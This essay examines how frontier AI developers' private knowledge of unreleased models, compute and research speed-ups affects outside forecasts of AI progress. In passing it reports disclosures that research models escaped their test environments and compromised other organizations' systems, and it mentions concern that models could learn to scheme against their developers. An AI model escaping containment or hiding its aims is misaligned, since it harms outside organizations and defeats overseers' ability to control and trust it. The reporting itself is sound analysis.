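# The information gap between frontier AI developers and outside forecasters

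## What insiders know that outside forecasters do not

A few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, covers the AI agents in use inside four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Unlike most people who publish forecasts of AI progress, people inside these companies know how good the unreleased models are, how much those models speed up the companies' own research, and how much computing power the next ones will get.

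An insider is someone with lawful access to a frontier developer's non-public information, usually an employee or executive. An outside forecaster is a person, panel, research group or market that predicts AI progress without routine access to that information. The information gap is the difference in what insiders and outside forecasters know that is relevant to the future of AI.

### Who forecasts from outside

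Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them alongside panels of AI experts. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates without any trading.

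A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), while markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. AI systems are now removing these limits, since they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions such as who will win an election. But they do little to close the information gap, because they normally work from the same public sources as everyone else.

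Research groups rely more on explicit models of trends. Epoch AI collects data on computing power and test scores. The AI Futures Project publishes scenarios that give dates for future events. The best known, *AI 2027* (2025), describes how AI companies might automate their own research.

Forecasts are usually reported as medians. A group's median is the middle answer. If five people expect an event in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2031, and it would still be 2031 if the last person had said 2200. A single forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2031 is therefore compatible with a serious chance that the event happens in 2028.

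### The measurements behind the forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Once the best models solve nearly every task, a better model cannot score much higher. Epoch AI partly solves this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, which it can apply to models that Epoch cannot access.

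A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs rather than how long the model takes. Evaluators time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time. Requiring 80% success gives a shorter horizon. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, a further three doublings. Anthropic put the current pace at one doubling roughly every four months. METR then found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI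 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure in the public models they tested.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, a common approximation is C = 6ND. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Frontier developers seldom publish N or D for their best models, so outsiders often have to estimate compute from how many chips a company used, how fast they ran and for how long.

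The research speed-up is how many times faster a developer improves its models than it did in a stated earlier period. With a speed-up of two, a developer makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. The part due to AI needs a separate estimate, because a developer can also go faster by hiring people or buying chips.

### Five kinds of private knowledge

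Most obviously, outsiders do not know the full capabilities of unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders have seen some of what these models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. The proof sets a lower bound on the model's mathematical ability, but it is less informative than a set of test scores because it doesn't show what the model can do in other areas. Developers occasionally publish scores for a model they have not released. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report that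 Anthropic issued in August 2026, notes that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, which selected organizations could already use.

Developers also know how much their models contribute to their own research. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have a strong motive to use their best systems for AI research, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labor. Only the company can measure directly how well this works. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under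 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures OpenAI released in November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. These results seem somewhat at odds with the September announcement. Much must depend on which tasks the company counts, and outsiders do not choose them.

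Compute plans are a third kind of inside information. A developer knows how many chips it has ordered, when they will arrive, and how it plans to divide them among training, experiments and paying customers. Outsiders may hear of a large data center but rarely learn how its chips will be divided. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff working inside Anthropic in the fall of 2026 reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, benchmarks and AI usage. No one can assemble that set of figures from public sources.

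Companies guard their training methods because rivals could copy them. Buck's essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get*, gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are rules for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them, and Buck thinks they would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on models that reason step by step, and it kept o1, its first such model, secret for about ten months. Buck does not think developers have many secrets this big today.

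Lastly, insiders know the results of safety tests. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece by Holz in *Science*, discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but observes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. Such results bear on forecasts because they are evidence of what a model can do and affect how long its developer will hold it back.

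### The ladder of access

The public can use released products and read what developers choose to publish. The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, capabilities and risks.

A well-connected researcher knows more than most outside forecasters. Buck, for example, follows the published work and the rumors and talks to company staff all the time. Most of his contacts in AI safety tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally let slip what sounds like an important commercial secret.

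Outside evaluators have more access. A few are now embedded evaluators, who have access close to an employee's under an agreement on what they may publish. Such agreements can include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove information from the evaluator's public report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The chair of a British House of Commons committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work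 hard for others to verify.

Employees know more than researchers like Buck, but companies restrict information about some projects even internally. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between his own and the chief executive's. Employees also learn little about other companies. They have to wait for a rival's announcement or exchange gossip, which can be wrong. Buck has heard, for example, that OpenAI mistakenly assumed its competitors already knew about its reasoning method. Employees of American developers were mostly as surprised as everyone else by the quality of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it.

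The chief executive has the most access to information, but only within a single company. Nobody has the same access across the whole industry, which is what forecasts of AI progress usually cover.

### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because its developer, Anthropic, later published several of the relevant dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Outsiders had no access to those signs. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR had already criticized the general practice of building models in secret and announcing them only on release, and warned that safety tests timed for the release could come after months of internal use.

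Before staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to review whether a model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic wrote in a separate risk update that staff used the model heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. An outsider reading the company's latest risk report in those weeks would have found no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

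Anthropic continued testing the model after its internal launch and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company also let a few external groups, including government organizations, examine the model while forecasters still had no test results.

On April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model, Anthropic published the system card and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Forecasters could read the scores, but most could not run the model, and they had to take some important judgments on trust. Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were above its previous trend, but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It also concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, though it was less confident in this conclusion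 than it had been for any earlier model. Whether the model crossed that threshold is close to the central question for anyone forecasting a research speed-up, and the evidence was mostly inside the company.

The public got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. In the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said safeguards would pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. Mythos Preview never had a general release, but the lag was 15 weeks if one counts to the first public model of its class. The gap soon reopened. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to July 15, five weeks after Fable 5 launched, and by then there was a Model 2.

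### Whether the gap should change how much outsiders count

If insiders have better evidence, perhaps outsiders' forecasts should count for less. The response to METR's report on Anthropic gives this some support. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that many people shortened their timelines as a result. Their earlier forecasts evidently lacked something insiders could see. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the difference between internal and public models to grow.

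Inside information has also suggested that outside forecasts were too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared outside extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, so the two horizons may not measure quite the same thing, but anyone who used the extrapolations to predict performance on real research was expecting far too much.

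Insiders may also have faults that outsiders lack. They have a financial stake in the technology, they see one company closely and the rest poorly, and they work among people who share their expectations. Their better evidence could still outweigh these faults, and past forecasts offer a way to check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. It found that superforecasters had expected much too little progress, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much.

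## How missing information distorts a forecast

A forecaster can reason well and still be wrong because her evidence is late, incomplete or slanted. Simple arithmetic shows which of these errors amount to a few months and which grow larger the further away the predicted event is.

### A lag in the level

Suppose that capability, measured for example by time horizon, doubles every D months, and that outsiders see each new level L months after insiders do. Capability doubles L/D times during that lag, so the level outsiders see is 2^(−L/D) of the current one. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of four months, they see 2^(−3/4), or 59%, of current capability. With the same lag and a doubling time of two months, they see 2^(−3/2), or 35%.

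If the last published level is three months old, an outsider who mistakes it for the current one but knows the right doubling time will predict every milestone only three months too late, whether it is one doubling away or ten. She can correct for the lag if she knows how long it is.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to measure the lag between its internal and released models when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unreleased models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4. Anthropic had therefore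 had a better model internally since September.

Index points can be converted roughly into time, though not into a fraction of capability. The internal models' scores rose by 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model represents about two months of progress.

### A hidden change of pace

A change in the doubling time causes a much larger error. Suppose it falls from four months to two when a milestone is five doublings away. An outsider whose information is three months old has not yet seen the change, so she expects the milestone in 20 months when it will arrive in 10, an error of ten months. In general, the error is the number of doublings remaining times the difference between the old and new doubling times, so for a milestone ten doublings away it would be 20 months. If the outsider also mistakes the three-month-old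 level for the current one, she counts 5.75 doublings instead of five and expects to wait 23 months.

The forecaster's error also lasts longer than the three-month lag. The first evidence of the new pace reaches her after three months, but one good model isn't enough to establish a trend. By the sixth month she has seen three months of fast progress, or 1.5 doublings instead of the 0.75 she expected. She may still wonder whether the difference is noise, even though more than half the time to the milestone has passed.

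METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that since 2024 the doubling time might have been three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster figure, so forecasters could easily treat it as speculation. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later METR update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the newer models. At that rate, time horizons grow about ten times a year, compared with about 3.3 times under the original estimate.

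Most of those scores were public, so secrecy explains only part of the delay. Because few models advance the frontier in any year, analysts can disagree about a change of pace long after it happens. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to November 2025, found that progress on Epoch's capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizons accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024. Insiders face the same difficulty, but they have more observations because they can test unreleased models and partly trained versions.

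Outsiders can sometimes see a change in a developer's pace without inside information. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the public index. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had about a year earlier when it introduced reasoning models. A single trend line for the whole industry hides that each company sped up once.

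Outsiders can't tell from the public scores what caused the acceleration. Many people think AI coding agents were speeding up Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the doubling time again, but a forecaster who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation has less reason to expect another acceleration.

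### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose which of their findings to publish, so the published numbers can all be true and still give a skewed picture. Suppose a new model improves on ten tests, by one point on the first, two on the second and so on up to ten. The average gain is 5.5 points. If the company advertises only its four largest gains, readers see an average of 8.5. If it instead withholds the three largest because rivals could learn too much from them, readers see an average of 4.

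Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping rivals. This may have led readers to underestimate the company, because the evidence most useful to a competitor is likely to concern whatever works unusually well. METR was at least free to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

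Even complete and accurate data on a metric can mislead forecasters if the metric doesn't cover the part of training that produced the gains. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902. But 机器之心 reports that the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. An outsider with only the loss figures would have missed nearly all of that progress. They would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 because its loss was lower, at 0.876, even though its index score was only 137.

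Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their figures as part of this argument. Each company chose which figures to release, though that doesn't make them wrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the figures are also hard to compare, because the companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic's index scores come from different test configurations.

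Publishing the same measures regularly would reduce the problem, since people would notice if a company dropped one after a bad quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, though the company chose them itself: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

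### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging many forecasts reduces the errors people make independently, but not an error they all share. Each person's error is b + e, where b is the same for everyone and e varies independently and at random around zero. As the group grows, the average of the e terms shrinks towards zero, but b doesn't change.

Suppose everyone has missed the change of pace described above, so that b is ten months, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 months. With four forecasters, the random part of the group's error is typically about six months (12 divided by the square root of four). With a thousand, it is less than half a month, but the group's forecast is still ten months late. The larger group looks more trustworthy because its average is more stable. The same is true of the median if the individual errors are symmetrical.

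Adding AI forecasters that read the same public sources does not reduce b. One person with different evidence could help more than another thousand forecasters without it, but the others would need a way to recognize that her evidence was better.

### Whether a model exists or the public can use it

Suppose forecasters had been asked whether Anthropic would have a model scoring above 185 on its own index by the end of November 2026. The correct answer would have been yes, because the internal model scored 186.3. If the question had covered only released models, the correct answer would have been no. Outsiders didn't learn of the internal score until December 4, so a platform that had to settle the first question on December 1 would probably have got it wrong.

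A forecaster could reasonably date Claude Mythos Preview to its internal launch, its limited release, or the release of the first public model in its class. Two forecasters could therefore give dates 15 weeks apart without disagreeing about the technology. Anyone scoring old forecasts has to check which event each question referred to.

Forecasting a model's release date also requires guessing what the company will decide. If a developer holds a model back because it considers the model too dangerous, a forecaster can be right about technical progress and still wrong about the release date. The date of internal deployment is more useful for predicting how soon AI will speed up AI research, since a company can use a model in its own research before anyone outside has access.

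### How outsiders estimate compute

Outsiders can see buildings much better than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database explains how analysts find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. The analysts count the cooling units and fans, then estimate how much heat this equipment can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document stated. Air quality permits offer another check because they list the backup diesel generators. The analysts work out how many chips the site can run from the power available.

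Epoch AI's power estimates for data centers are fairly good. Its analysis suggests that each has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Six sources on OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), and the analysts sometimes cannot tell which company uses a site.

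Chip sales give a separate estimate of the world total. A second *Methodology* from Epoch AI describes dividing Nvidia's revenue by the estimated prices of its chips. Through October 2025, this gave 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips and 2.54 million from the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million, so the Hopper estimate was about 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate about 15% too low. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* reports the least confidence in its figures for Trainium, an Amazon chip that Anthropic uses in large numbers. The building and sales estimates can also share errors, because Epoch AI often infers which chips a data center contains from its own estimates of who owns them.

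Company accounts, public statements and leaks help connect the chips to a developer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at around 70% of OpenAI's. Reported cloud bills put Anthropic's spending at just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have expanded late in the year, which would explain some of the difference, and Epoch AI settled on the equivalent of one million H100s or more. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

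A company's total number of chips reveals very little about any one model. A million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so they could complete 10²⁶ operations in roughly three days or 10²⁷ in a month. A satellite image can't show which of these happened, and no company devotes all its chips to one training run.

### Anthropic's statement about its training compute

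In December 2026 Anthropic announced that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. It had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

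Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates from outside, revised his own estimate in the same thread. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Claude Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His assumptions included 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 120 training tokens for each. The approximation C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is active parameters and D is training tokens, then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁶. He now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each may be closer, which gives 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or 7.3 × 10²⁵.

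Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the estimate fell by a factor of four. The number of parameters affects the estimate twice, directly and through the amount of data. Nesov had also used the price of running the model and a plausible profit margin to check its size. To make the smaller model fit these figures, he had to assume that Anthropic's chips ran less efficiently than he had thought. An estimate with so many adjustable assumptions can look consistent and still be far off.

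"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument because it wants lower legal thresholds for training compute. But it knows the real figures, so outsiders, who were guessing, should substantially cut their estimates for the smaller models.

### What a compute error does to estimates of algorithmic progress

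Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of compute. To estimate it, researchers work out how much compute older methods would have needed to match a model, then divide by the compute the developer actually used. If they think the developer used four times as much compute as it did, their estimate will be a quarter of the true gain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a common capability scale without assuming how capability depends on compute. Converting gains on that scale into efficiency gains does require compute figures, and the paper estimates that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. Suppose an analyst gets the same rate by comparing two models released two years apart, a 36-fold gain in total. If her compute figure is right for the earlier model but four times too high for the later one, the true gain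 is 144-fold, or twelvefold a year.

An overestimate that is equally large for every model would cancel out in this comparison, but one that grows over time would distort it. A growing overestimate seems quite likely here. Epoch AI acknowledges having limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. If developers had stopped following the earlier trend, in which training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, anyone who extended it to fill the gap would have produced increasingly inaccurate estimates.

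Misjudging how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms matters most when growth in compute slows. Two analysts might agree that compute and algorithms together have improved AI training 24-fold a year, but one thinks compute grew fourfold and algorithms sixfold, while the other thinks compute grew twofold and algorithms twelvefold. Their forecasts are the same as long as both trends continue. If training compute stops growing, the first expects sixfold progress a year and the second expects twelvefold. Epoch AI thinks that within a few years Anthropic and OpenAI could become unable to keep growing faster than the chip industry. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's view is closer to the second analyst's, since he thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training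 run.

Even with better compute figures, forecasters could not fully separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Some apparent algorithmic progress is therefore available only to developers with enough compute to benefit from it.

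Outsiders also need to know how much compute goes into experiments. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. A forecaster who leaves it out will credit AI with some of the progress that came from more compute, and may expect AI to accelerate its own development more than it will.

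## The view that outsiders are only a few months behind

Some researchers outside the frontier developers think they miss little of importance. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the gap in an essay on inside information, which he wrote with Anders Cairns Woodruff and Redwood published on May 11, 2026. His median guess was that an employee's access to one company's secrets would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

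### The crystal-ball comparison

Buck imagines a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now, including published research, news and the rumors that reach him. He asks what value of n would make it as useful to him as taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learning whatever an employee there normally learns. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

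The 2.5 months is therefore not an estimate of how long companies keep secrets. An employee might know something about her company's training methods that stays private for three years. A crystal ball showing the next 2.5 months would not reveal it, but would show releases, papers and gossip from every company. The comparison also covers only one employer. A crystal ball would presumably have to see further ahead to match knowing the secrets of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

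Buck uses "useful" to mean useful for making AI go well, and forecasting is only part of that. He also wants to know how companies will train and deploy powerful models, and which safety measures are worth working on. A forecaster who cared only about dates would value the job and the crystal ball differently, so her n could be higher or lower than his.

Most forecasters also know less than Buck does. Redwood is based at Constellation, an AI safety hub that has many offices for people who work at frontier developers, according to *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026). A member of the public who reads only published material is already behind Buck, and the 2.5 months adds to that gap. Buck places the employee in his comparison a little over halfway between himself and a chief executive. If each part of that gap were equally valuable, the chief executive's knowledge would be worth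 a little under five months to him.

### What the secrets are about

Buck thinks employees' most important advantage is in safety practice. They know how their company trains models to behave as intended, which problems come up and how it fixes them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks the details could affect whether a model learns to scheme, meaning to hide its aims from its developer. One reader replied that character training was already fairly open, since OpenAI and Anthropic both write about how they want their models to behave. Some employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk from misaligned AI, while others said it hadn't changed them much.

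He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second and knowledge of algorithms last. He thinks no publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1 matters for understanding how to align AI, though some matter slightly for forecasting its economic effects. A forecaster would probably rank the areas differently. Knowing about safety practice does little to help her predict when a capability will arrive, whereas learning of an unreleased model or an undisclosed gain in efficiency could change her predicted dates a lot.

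### Secrets that later came out

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck would have liked to know during those months that the model was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected. For the reasoning model o1, he counts ten months from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Q* may have started earlier, so OpenAI may have kept the secret for longer. But this count starts from a research project rather than a finished model, and OpenAI's staff may not have known from the start how good o1 would be.

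The Chinchilla scaling laws affected forecasts in another way, because outsiders did not know what to extrapolate. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models and found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Under the approximation C = 6ND, a developer with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much data. Developers had mostly been enlarging their models without adding data. *Is the scaling race finally on* was written the week after DeepMind's paper appeared. Its author had predicted a phase of massive scaling a year earlier, and was confused to see companies repeatedly replicate GPT-3 without going far beyond its size, until DeepMind's paper offered an explanation.

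Buck's claim that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws is hard to check, but there was a hint in 2021. The Decoder's *OpenAI first insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-4 at an online meetup with about 250 people and later had a summary of his remarks removed. In a forum discussion, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, people recalled him saying that GPT-4 would use much more compute without being much bigger. That roughly fits the Chinchilla laws, since the extra compute has to go into more training data. Their memories differed on whether he had said that OpenAI would train the model for longer. The remark doesn't prove that OpenAI had the laws, but it gave the people at the meetup a clue that most forecasters lacked.

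Inside information could also have lowered some forecasts. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough to produce massive gains in capability. At least one outside scenario of rapid progress had partly relied on such gains.

Buck can only give examples of secrets that came out, and the most important ones may still be private. One reader had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that information flowed much more freely between companies than from companies to open-source developers. The staff Buck asked gave similar answers, which probably support his estimate better than the historical cases do, because the staff know some of their employers' secrets.

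### Why a secret might not last

Competition is Buck's main reason for thinking that outsiders now learn about capabilities quickly. OpenAI had a large lead when it held back GPT-4, and he doubts that it could still withhold a leading model for seven months. He notes that Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its internal launch. Later evidence is broadly consistent with his view, since the scores Anthropic released in December put its best internal model only about two months ahead of its best public one. Despite this competition, developers withheld several models in 2025 and 2026.

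Another argument for this view comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers reveal much about their training methods, including reinforcement learning, but keep some details private, such as the mix of training data. Buck also argues that because these developers have less compute and worse data than the leading companies, one would expect them to be much further behind than they are if they also lacked important algorithms.

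The size of the gap seems to support him. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, at about seven months and attributes it to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as in an example in the previous section, the combined gain is 24-fold a year. A tenfold advantage in compute is then worth log 10 / log 24 of a year, or almost nine months. On these assumptions, compute could explain the whole lead without secret methods.

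Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, weakens the argument because it lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without knowing how its makers produced them. Buck acknowledges that open-weight developers probably did a lot of this, so their algorithms are further behind than their models' scores suggest. Another of his readers denied that the open models were close at all, arguing that the gap is much bigger outside coding and agentic tasks, where their developers concentrate. The reader added that these developers have less incentive to keep test questions out of the training data, but agreed that the leading companies have few secret methods and attributed their lead mostly to compute.

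That explanation became harder to accept in December, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If its training runs were smaller than outsiders thought, more of its lead must come from methods, data or experiments that outsiders cannot see.

Information also spreads because people talk. Buck often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a long-running forum thread, gives a more recent example. OpenAI researchers told Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The result would settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster had spent a year working on the problem with a collaborator at Anthropic. Most forecasters aren't told such things, and they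 learned of this one only because Buckmaster talked about it publicly.

Buck's last argument, that ChatGPT's reception and the quality of DeepSeek V3 surprised insiders too, seems weaker. Those surprises were about the public's reaction and a Chinese rival's model, so employees could have failed to foresee both and still have known far more than outsiders about their own company's next model.

### What a well-connected outsider knew in April 2026

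Just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Buck's colleague Ryan Greenblatt published *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of his best guesses about what was already happening, much of it inside the companies. He described it as a scenario forecast for the present.

Greenblatt knew the names of the next models, Mythos at Anthropic and Spud at OpenAI, and expected them to be significantly more capable, largely because of better or larger-scale pretraining. Some information about Anthropic's model had already leaked because an error in the company's website software had exposed internal documents, according to *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*.

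His numbers were much less certain. He guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He first put Mythos's training compute at about 10²⁷ operations, then halved that estimate. For the lower figure, he assumed Anthropic had used a third of a data center with 500,000 Amazon chips for three months, at about 30% of their peak speed. A reader who made slightly different assumptions got 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than two and a half times his lower figure.

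Greenblatt also gave a 60% chance that within six months an AI system with $1 million of compute per target could, without human help, build a complete attack on one of the ten most important consumer software targets, such as the Chrome browser. Within days, Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview had already done to operating systems and browsers. Those results may not have met his exact standard, but anyone at Anthropic who had seen them would have had good reason to give a probability above 60%.

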